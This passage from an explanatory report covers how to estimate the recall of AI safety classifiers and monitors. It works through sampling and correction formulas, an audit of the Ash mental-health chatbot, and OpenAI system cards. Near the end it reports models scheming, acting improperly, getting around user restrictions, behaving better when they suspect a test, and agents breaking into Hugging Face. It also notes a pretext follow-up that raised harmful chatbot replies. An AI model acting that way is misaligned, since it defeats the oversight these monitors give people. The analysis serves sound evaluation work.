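Wei and colleagues also estimated how many personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. For each community, an annotator labelled 400 comments that were still visible.

| Community | Comments removed | Attacks among visible comments | Estimated recall (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 0.8% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 0.7% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
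| r/wow | 0.8% | 4.3% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 0.9% | 4.0% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 2.1% | 3.0% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 7.7% | 1.5% | 83.6% |

The recall figures are upper bounds because Wei and colleagues counted every removal as a correctly identified attack. They did this because the text of many removed comments was no longer available. This matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only one in ten removals there were a personal attack, recall would be 36% instead of 84%. The figures also combine removals by people and by automated tools.

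The published confidence intervals look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, Wei and colleagues give an interval of 1.25% to 1.75% for the attack rate, which is within 17% of the estimate. But they calculate that getting within 20% would take about 5,000 labels, and they had 400. If those 400 comments are treated as a simple random sample, the six attacks among them give an interval of about 0.6% to 3.2%. Even if every removal were correct, recall would then be between 72% and 94%, rather than the published 81% to 86%. The broad ranking of the communities probably still holds.

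### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends the same idea from groups to individual conversations. The company gives each conversation its own chance of selection, usually higher for higher scores, and divides each miss by that chance:

estimated misses = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the misses that reviewers find.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952) counts each sampled miss as one divided by its chance of selection, so a miss with a one in two chance counts as two, and a miss with a one in 30 chance counts as 30.

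Several large companies use this approach. Liu describes YouTube's version, which measures how common violating videos are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) presents a system at Pinterest that produces daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals. A language model labels the sampled content, so the estimates depend on its errors as well as on the sampling. The paper analyzes that dependence. Meta published sampling software called ml_sampler in 2017, according to the Pinterest paper.

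Every conversation must have some chance of selection, a condition stated in *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which estimates how well classifiers recognise rare categories. A very small chance meets this condition but can make the estimate erratic. If reviewers found a miss that had a one in 10,000 chance of selection, that single conversation would add 10,000 misses to the estimated total. The company can reduce this risk by setting a minimum chance for every conversation, but reviewers would then have to read more harmless ones.

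Confidence intervals are also harder to calculate when a few heavily weighted finds make up most of the total. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops a statistical model for this problem, applied to rare driving events at Waymo. *Needle in a Haystack*, by Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), presents a method that updates the selection chances as labels come in, and proves that its estimates converge on the right answer. They designed it for tasks where there may be a million ordinary items for each rare one.

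### Correcting a model judge with human labels

A model judge can read all 997,000 unflagged conversations, but its count of misses will be wrong. Suppose it catches 80% of the harmful ones and correctly passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It then marks about 10,600 conversations as harmful, of which only about 640 are real misses. Two common methods correct such a count with a smaller set of human labels.

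#### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Rogan and Gladen published the older correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. The share of conversations that the judge marks includes both real misses and false alarms:

marked share = judge's recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (judge's recall + specificity − 1).

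In the example, this is (0.01063 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.08%, which is correct. But the company has to estimate the judge's recall and specificity from human labels, and at such a low rate, a tiny error in specificity makes the result very inaccurate.

| Estimated specificity (true value 99%) | Corrected false omission rate | Misses | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.05% | Impossible | Impossible |
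| 99.0% | 0.08% | 800 | 60% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% | 2,060 | 37% |

If the company measured specificity on 1,000 harmless conversations, an error of 0.1 points would be ordinary. Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge of film recommendations whose specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 96.8% and set the estimate to zero whenever the judge marked less than 3.2% of items. This is reasonable in a study of common events, but for the AI company it could turn an uninformative measurement into an apparent recall of 100%.

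The correction also fails if the judge marks nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a defect rate of zero from their quality check can't be corrected, because the check would give zero however many defects there were.

#### When the judge saves labels

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human review alone, given the same number of human labels. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless items, it is more precise under their formula only when the true rate of harmful items is between about 6% and 94%. If it is right 99% of the time, the rate must still be above about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on a dataset of chatbot comparisons met the condition, although one did on an easier dataset.

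The newer correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's recall and specificity. People label a random sample of the same traffic, and the company subtracts the judge's average error in that sample:

true rate = judge's rate in all traffic − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample).

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumption about the judge model. Suppose people find 20 misses in 25,000 unflagged conversations (0.08%), and the judge marks 270 of the same conversations as misses (1.08%). The judge therefore overstates the rate by one percentage point. If it marks 1.063% of all unflagged conversations, subtracting that point gives an estimated miss rate of 0.063%, or about 630 misses per million unflagged conversations.

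That estimate is valid but very imprecise. Its margin of error is 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.035 for the human labels alone, because the judge's false alarms vary by chance far more than the misses do. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this weakness by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative:

true rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample).

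With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it does not use the judge. In the example, the best λ is about 0.06.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of all three corrections and proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The table applies the paper's formulas to a judge that catches 80% of harmful conversations, and shows how many human labels are needed to estimate the 0.08% rate to within 20%. It assumes that the judge labels far more conversations than people do. Without a judge, the estimate would need 120,000 human labels.

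| Judge's specificity | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.4 million | 1.5 million | 114,000 |
| 99.9% | 265,000 | 174,000 | 83,000 |
| 99.99% | 53,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 |

A judge with 99% specificity therefore saves almost no labeling, and two of the corrections would require more labels than there are unflagged conversations. The judge is far more useful for choosing which conversations people read. If the company treats the marked and unmarked conversations as two strata and allocates labels optimally between them, it needs only about 34,000 labels, even with the 99% judge. About 5,700 of those would come from the marked conversations.

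#### Reusing an old correction

Human labels are expensive, so a company may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them every month. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula stays unbiased when harm becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. PPI lacks this advantage because its correction is an average over one mix of conversations.

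*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the judge's error rates change. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Applying one model's correction to both produced a confident conclusion that the wrong model was more accurate.

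A company comparing two assistants, or this month's traffic with last year's, could make the same mistake. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model with a confidence interval, and the difference between models. Lee and colleagues ask for confidence intervals that include uncertainty from both the human labels and the judged sample. For a recall estimate, readers would also need to know how many misses people confirmed, because a corrected rate based on five misses is weak evidence however many conversations the judge evaluated.

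### Reviewer errors

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless unflagged conversations as harmful, the estimated recall would drop from 60% to 40%. If they instead overlooked a quarter of the real misses, the estimate would rise to 67%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct either error.

In Wei and colleagues' Reddit study, a second person labelled 100 comments and agreed with the annotator on 96. That is good agreement for a subjective task, but the 4% disagreement is larger than the 1.5% attack rate on r/legaladvice. e-Discovery Team's *In Legal Search Exact Recall Can Never Be Known* (2014) argues that exact recall is unknowable in large document collections, even with unlimited money, citing human error and vague definitions of relevance.

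False misses are easy to correct because a second reviewer has to reread only the few conversations that the first marked harmful. Overlooked misses are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of conversations marked harmless. *ToxicChat* used GPT-4 to search the prompts that its annotators had labelled non-toxic, which can catch some of their errors but not those that GPT-4 also makes. Reviewers should also work without seeing a model's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge model's answer, and the paper acknowledges that seeing this answer pulls people's labels towards it.

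### Groups that nobody samples

Weighting can correct for a group that reviewers sampled lightly, but not for one they never sampled. Such a group can easily arise, as it did in the first stage of *ToxicChat*. The team collected 7,599 prompts from users of a public chatbot and labelled 4,668 of them non-toxic without reading them, because Perspective, a toxicity classifier, had given them very low scores. People labelled the other 2,931.

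The team had checked this shortcut on a trial set that people had labelled in full. Excluding prompts with low Perspective scores would have removed only one of the 48 toxic prompts. With so few examples, the true share of toxic prompts excluded could be as high as 11%. The check is also somewhat optimistic because the team chose the score cutoff using the same trial set.

The team calculated each classifier's recall only on the prompts that people had labelled. Toxic prompts with very low Perspective scores therefore couldn't count as misses for any classifier, including Perspective. The effect on the published figures is probably small. Perspective's recall was 2.7%, and it would drop only to about 2.4% if the filter had excluded 11% of the toxic prompts. Labelling a random sample of 300 excluded prompts would have been a better check. If none were toxic, the rule of three would give an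 upper limit of about 47 toxic prompts in the excluded group.

The same shortcut is riskier when harm is rarer. If the company in the worked example assumed that its 985,000 very-low-scoring conversations were all harmless, it would count about 600 misses and report a recall of 67% instead of 60%. If one in 133 of those 985,000 were harmful, true recall would be 13%, but the company would still report 67%.

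Privacy rules can also leave some groups unsampled. If reviewers can't read traffic from customers with zero data retention, the company can report a recall estimate for its other customers, but it can't assume that recall is the same for both groups.

### What platforms publish

Social media companies already use sampling to measure prevalence. In 2024, Wei and colleagues knew of only three that published the results: Facebook, YouTube and Snap. Facebook labels a sample of the content that people saw to estimate how much of it broke the rules. Meta still published prevalence figures in 2026.

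A company could combine such figures with its removals to calculate recall, and Wei and colleagues suspect that large platforms do this internally. Outsiders usually can't. Facebook, for example, reports prevalence as a share of views but removals as a count of pieces of content, and one post may have a million views or none. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning is also a prevalence figure. To calculate recall from it, we would need to know how many of those users OpenAI's classifier correctly flagged.

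The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. They must report at least once a year, or every six months if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A draft reporting template from 2023 included only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", but the current one also lists precision and recall, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

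Besides the choice of measure, Wei and colleagues identify two choices that the law leaves open and that affect the recall figure in these reports. A platform could count illegal content or content that breaks its own terms. It could also measure recall over everything visible on the platform or only over content that users have reported. Using only reported content requires much less review because that content is more likely to break the rules, but it leaves out every violation that nobody reported.

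## Audits of deployed assistants

*Beyond Simulations*, an audit of a mental health chatbot called Ash, applies a model judge, human review and random sampling to real conversations. It appeared in January 2026 and was later revised. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company supported a fifth author's research.

### How the audit worked

Ash has two safeguards for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The assistant is trained to recognise risk and give crisis resources such as 988, the US crisis line. A separate classifier reads the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Its first stage is a model tuned for high recall, and its second is a slower language model that checks the first stage's flags. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

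The classifier can miss a conversation at either stage. If the first stage caught 95% of at-risk conversations and the second confirmed 80% of those, the classifier's recall would be 76%. The audit measures only the final result, so it can't show which stage caused a miss.

The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A model judge, which the team had refined against psychologists' ratings, assessed each conversation four times for suicide or self-harm risk. Two clinical psychologists read each conversation that the classifier had not flagged but in which the judge found risk at least once in the September sample, or at least three times in the December sample. A third psychologist settled any disagreement.

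| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive verdicts required | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Marked by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Not flagged, so read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and the assistant gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

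The psychologists confirmed risk in 16% of the conversations they read from September and 51% of those from December. The stricter threshold saved them a lot of reading, but it left out every conversation the judge had marked only once or twice, so the drop from 45 misses to 35 doesn't show that the classifier improved.

The same goes for the drop from three failures to none. All three September failures involved self-harm rather than suicide, and at least one was so ambiguous that a judge might well mark it in only one or two runs. The psychologists would not have seen a conversation like that in December.

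### Classifier misses and end-to-end failures

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases over the two months. The assistant still gave crisis resources in 77 of these known misses, or 96% (95% confidence interval about 89% to 99%). In the other three, both the classifier and the assistant failed.

This result is more encouraging than Karne's, in which text guards tended to miss the same softly worded requests that the assistant answered. One reason may be that Ash's assistant can use the earlier conversation. One user set up a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the assistant interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. However, we can't tell whether the two safeguards fail independently without knowing how often the assistant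 also gave crisis resources in conversations that the classifier flagged.

In the first of the three failures, the user wrote "SH" in the last message of a conversation that had not otherwise mentioned self-harm. The psychologists agreed that "SH" could mean self-harm. In the second, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but gave no crisis line. In the third, Ash calmed a user who had urges to self-harm but did not give a crisis line. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and later left a comment thanking Ash for its help.

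*Beyond Simulations* describes these as edge cases rather than true false negatives. That is reasonable for the first, but the other two meet the audit's own definition of a failure, which is confirmed risk with no crisis resources provided. The third might not be a failure if the audit counted by user instead of by conversation.

With only three failures, a few difficult judgements could change the result. The psychologists agreed with each other in 97% of the cases they reviewed, which is very good, but they disagreed on 11 cases, more than the number of failures.

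#### Four rates from three failures

The failure rate depends heavily on what we divide by.

| Three failures as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations marked by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Real cases among those marked | At most 536 | At least 0.56% |
| Confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 80 | 3.75% |

The paper's abstract calls the 0.38% an "end-to-end system false negative rate", but it is a share of all 800 conversations, and the psychologists found no risk in 264 of them. At most 536 were real cases, so at least 0.56% of real cases ended in failure. None of the four rates is the classifier's miss rate, which counts all 80 misses, including those the assistant made up for.

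These rates also assume that nothing went wrong in the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier marked. The psychologists' main review skipped those conversations. The classifier triggers the banner automatically, but the banner can come too late in a conversation to help.

The choice of denominator also affects the paper's comparison with benchmarks, because every benchmark prompt is risky but very few real conversations are. The researchers tested the assistant without its classifier on prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It gave harmful responses to 0.4% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10% after a follow-up message said "This is for a presentation." The paper concludes that failure rates are far higher on test sets than in real use.

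In the audit, the assistant failed in 3.75% of the cases where the classifier had missed the risk. This is the closest real-world equivalent to the two benchmark figures and falls between them, but the comparison is loose because the benchmark counts harmful replies and the audit counts missing crisis resources.

### How much the judge missed

The psychologists' main review can't reveal at-risk conversations that both the judge and the classifier missed. To check the judge, clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing its verdicts. They found six true cases, all of which were among the 11 conversations the judge had marked.

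The judge's recall in this sample is therefore 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Its precision is 54.5% (6 out of 11), with an interval from 23% to 83%.

The clinicians found no true cases among the other 589 conversations. By the rule of three, the judge misses risk in less than about 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of the sample contained any risk, so the judge could still miss a large share of the risky conversations. If it found risk in 1% of conversations and missed it in another 0.5%, its recall would be 67%.

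In 20,000 conversations, 0.5% would be 100 at-risk conversations that the judge never marked, more than the 80 classifier misses the audit found. Such omissions could also affect the paper's figure of zero failures in 20,000 for suicide risk, because people read fewer than 1,000 of the conversations and the figure relies on the judge's verdicts for the rest. *Beyond Simulations* acknowledges that its failure rate is a lower bound because clinicians reviewed only a selected subset.

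If the classifier had missed 100 unmarked cases and the assistant had failed in 3.75% of them, there would be only about four more failures. However, conversations subtle enough for both the judge and the classifier to miss are probably harder for the assistant too, so the assistant's failure rate on them could be much higher.

### The classifier's own recall

The paper doesn't report the classifier's recall, so the estimates below are rough calculations from its published December counts. The judge marked 224 conversations, and the classifier flagged 156 of them. Psychologists confirmed 35 cases among the other 68.

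The main review left out the 156 conversations, so we don't know how many were real cases. If all of them were, the classifier caught 156 of 191 cases, or 82%, which is the highest its recall could be among the cases the judge marked.

The judge's precision gives a second estimate. If 54.5% of the 224 conversations were real cases, there were 122 in total. Subtracting the 35 that the classifier missed leaves 87 that it caught, for a recall of 71%.

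| Assumption | Real cases among the 156 | All real cases marked by the judge | Classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every classifier flag is right | 156 | 191 | 82% |
| Judge's precision is 83% | 151 | 186 | 81% |
| Judge's precision is 54.5% | 87 | 122 | 71% |
| Flagged conversations are as likely to be real cases as unflagged ones | 80 | 115 | 70% |
| Judge's precision is 23% | 17 | 52 | 33% |

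The second and last rows use the ends of the confidence interval for the judge's precision, so on that evidence alone recall could be anywhere from 33% to 81%. The lowest figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that the classifier did worse than chance on the conversations the judge had marked. Only 11% of those it flagged would be real cases, compared with 51% of those it passed over.

If we assume instead that the classifier does at least as well as chance among these conversations, its recall is at least as high as its flag rate among them, which is 70% (156 out of 224). The discussion of Clio's clusters explains why. The assumption is plausible but not certain, because Ash's classifier can show a banner for a past or non-acute mention of suicide, which a psychologist may not count as current risk. If many of the 156 were of that kind, recall could be somewhat below 70%.

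The same reasoning gives a much wider range for September. The classifier flagged 300 of the 576 conversations that the judge marked, so its recall among those cases was between 52% and 87%. The judge's 54.5% precision can't narrow this range because it probably doesn't apply to September's looser threshold. The judge marked 1.8% of the random sample, which is close to December's 2.2% but far from September's 5.8%.

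#### From the judge's cases to all cases

The classifier's 71% recall applies to at-risk conversations that the judge also recognised. It would apply to all at-risk conversations only if the classifier did equally well on the ones the judge missed. If the judge's recall were 54%, the bottom of its interval, and the classifier missed everything the judge missed, the classifier's true recall would be 39%. If the judge caught every at-risk conversation, the estimate would stay at 71%.

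Prevalence provides a rough check. If 1% of conversations are at risk, as in the random sample, December had about 100 such conversations. The classifier missed at least 35 of them, so its recall was at most 65%. That is a little lower than the estimate from the judge's precision, but the two are compatible because a prevalence estimated from six cases is very imprecise. Its 95% interval is about 37 to 216 at-risk conversations in 10,000, so the upper limit on recall could be from 5% to 84%.

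The most direct estimate of the classifier's recall would be the share of the six true cases in the random sample that it flagged, but the paper doesn't report that number. This estimate would be free of the judge's errors, but imprecise with only six cases. If the classifier had flagged four of them, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 22% to 96%.

Reading the 156 conversations would be more useful because it would remove the largest unknown in the December estimate. It would also take less reading than the psychologists' review of 276 conversations from September. The audit excluded the 156 because its purpose was to find users who received no help, and these users should have seen a banner. An audit designed to measure recall would have to include them.

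Ash is also an unusually favourable case for this kind of audit. People come to it for mental health support, so about 1% of its conversations contain suicide or self-harm risk, five times the prevalence in the worked example. The users in the audit had agreed to share their conversations and may differ from those who did not.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures on distressed users, published in an October 2025 post, cover far more people than the Ash audit but give less information about detection. Besides its estimate for weekly users, OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. It describes detecting such conversations as ongoing research. In a footnote, OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives "to get useful recall" and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It doesn't report in the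 post what recall it achieved.

Without the system's recall and precision, we can't tell whether OpenAI's 0.05% is too high or too low. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it corrected the figure for detection errors. If it only counted the messages its system flagged, the figure could be far off in either direction. By the recall formula given earlier, a system with 60% recall and 40% precision would overstate prevalence by half, while one with 40% recall and 80% precision would report only half the true figure.

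Estimates of change over time are less sensitive to low recall. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Low recall would not distort that percentage if detection worked the same way before and after the update and responses improved as much in the conversations the system missed as in those it detected.

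Unsatisfactory responses may have fallen less in the at-risk conversations that the detection system misses, because the assistant could still respond badly to the same subtle signs of distress that the system overlooks. Suppose the system detects 60% of at-risk conversations, and unsatisfactory responses fall by 65% in those but by only 20% in the rest. If both groups started with the same rate of unsatisfactory responses, the overall reduction would be 47%.

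OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 followed its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company already knew what these conversations were about, so the result measures the assistant's replies and does not show whether a classifier would have recognised the conversations.

### OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a published report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, includes one measurement that uses a sample similar to the random one needed to estimate recall. The company took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model replace the last reply in each, and used automatic labels to estimate how many of the new replies broke its rules.

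For harassment, an estimated 99.9534% of replies comply, which leaves 466 violations per million. The card doesn't give the labels' recall or precision beside this figure. If the labelling system missed half of the violations, the true number would be over 900 per million. If it wrongly marked one harmless reply in 2,000 as a violation, the resulting false alarms, about 500 per million, would be enough to account for the whole estimate.

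OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the last one, so a consistent labeling error matters little. The estimates also exclude OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects fewer violations in actual use than estimated.

The company could also use the same sample to estimate its production classifier's recall, by running the classifier on the replies labelled as violations and counting how many it flags. With automatic labels, this would have the same weakness as any overlap estimate, so people would also need to check a sample of the labels, including some for replies marked as compliant.

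#### The cybersecurity monitor

GPT-5.4 Thinking also has a monitor for cybersecurity misuse, which works in two stages like Ash's classifier. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, and if it is, a slower reasoning model checks whether the reply is allowed. The second stage doesn't run on conversations that the first stage misses, so the monitor's recall can't be higher than the first stage's.

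The card's description of this monitor gives neither precision nor recall. OpenAI describes the second stage as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed many softly worded requests in Karne's experiment. That result doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's monitor, because Karne's version applied a different policy and read only the request, while OpenAI's also checks the reply.

OpenAI may well have measured recall without publishing it. The card's account of the safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI withholds some of the report's details partly because they could help attackers. This concern is reasonable, since a list of the kinds of misuse that a monitor often misses would help attackers evade it. A single overall recall figure would help them much less, though outsiders would also learn less from it.

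In the cybersecurity tests reported in the card, the assistant avoided unsafe replies in 97.8% of cases taken from anonymised production data and 98.7% of synthetic ones. The company chose the cases partly from conversations its classifiers had flagged and partly by grouping similar conversations, and it warns that they don't represent ordinary use. These scores measure how well the assistant behaves, so they can't be used to estimate the monitor's recall, which the card doesn't report.

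OpenAI automatically blocks high-risk messages for customers who have zero data retention and have not joined its programme for trusted cybersecurity users. It mentions human review only for certain cases outside this group. Because there are no stored conversations for people to read, the company would have to estimate the monitor's recall on this traffic from planted examples or from other customers' conversations.

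#### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The card does report recall for another kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning and actions to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI tested these monitors in 24 artificial environments and reports their true-positive rate (recall) and the share of acceptable behaviour they correctly pass. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

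The tests also show how labels can distort recall. The monitors' scores fell in tests for scheming, where a model secretly works against its instructions. Staff read some of the errors and found that the monitor and the grading system that supplied the correct answers often defined misconduct differently. In some apparent misses, for example, the model had attempted something improper and then admitted it, which the grading system counted as misconduct but the monitor did not flag. OpenAI concluded that the fall probably had more to do with the test than with the monitor, and plans to drop this test until it fixes the mismatch.

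The test also included relatively few cases of misconduct, so the company advises caution about the true-positive rate. Even a precise figure would measure recall on a benchmark, not in real use.

### Tests on past incidents

Companies also test monitors on known incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that checks a long-running agent's work for signs that it is getting around a user's restrictions or a safety boundary. The company built its tests from earlier failures. According to IT Brief UK, it then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions, and reported that the new controls caught far more of them.

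Such a replay is a good test of whether the company has fixed a known problem. It is weak evidence about recall, because the company can replay only incidents it noticed. The company may also have designed the new controls with these incidents in mind, in which case the controls should do better on them than on new incidents.

IT Brief UK reports that when the monitor pauses an agent, the user can review the case and decide whether the agent should continue. These decisions could help the company estimate the monitor's precision but, again, not its recall, because users review only the cases it flags.

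OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more explicit about this limitation. Six days after publishing the card, the company added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In the note, the company also asks readers to consider the limitations of monitoring and the model's awareness that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests of a monitor may not include the misconduct that the monitor would need to catch in use.

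OpenAI made a more confident claim about a July 2026 incident in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on retrospective tests, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. This suggests that those safeguards were not fully in place where the agents were running.

A monitor's coverage therefore matters as much as its quality. If a monitor catches 80% of harmful activity where it runs, but a quarter of all harmful activity happens elsewhere, its overall recall is 60%. The retrospective test also covers only one incident. Even if the safeguards would certainly have stopped it, one success in one trial gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 2.5% to 100%.
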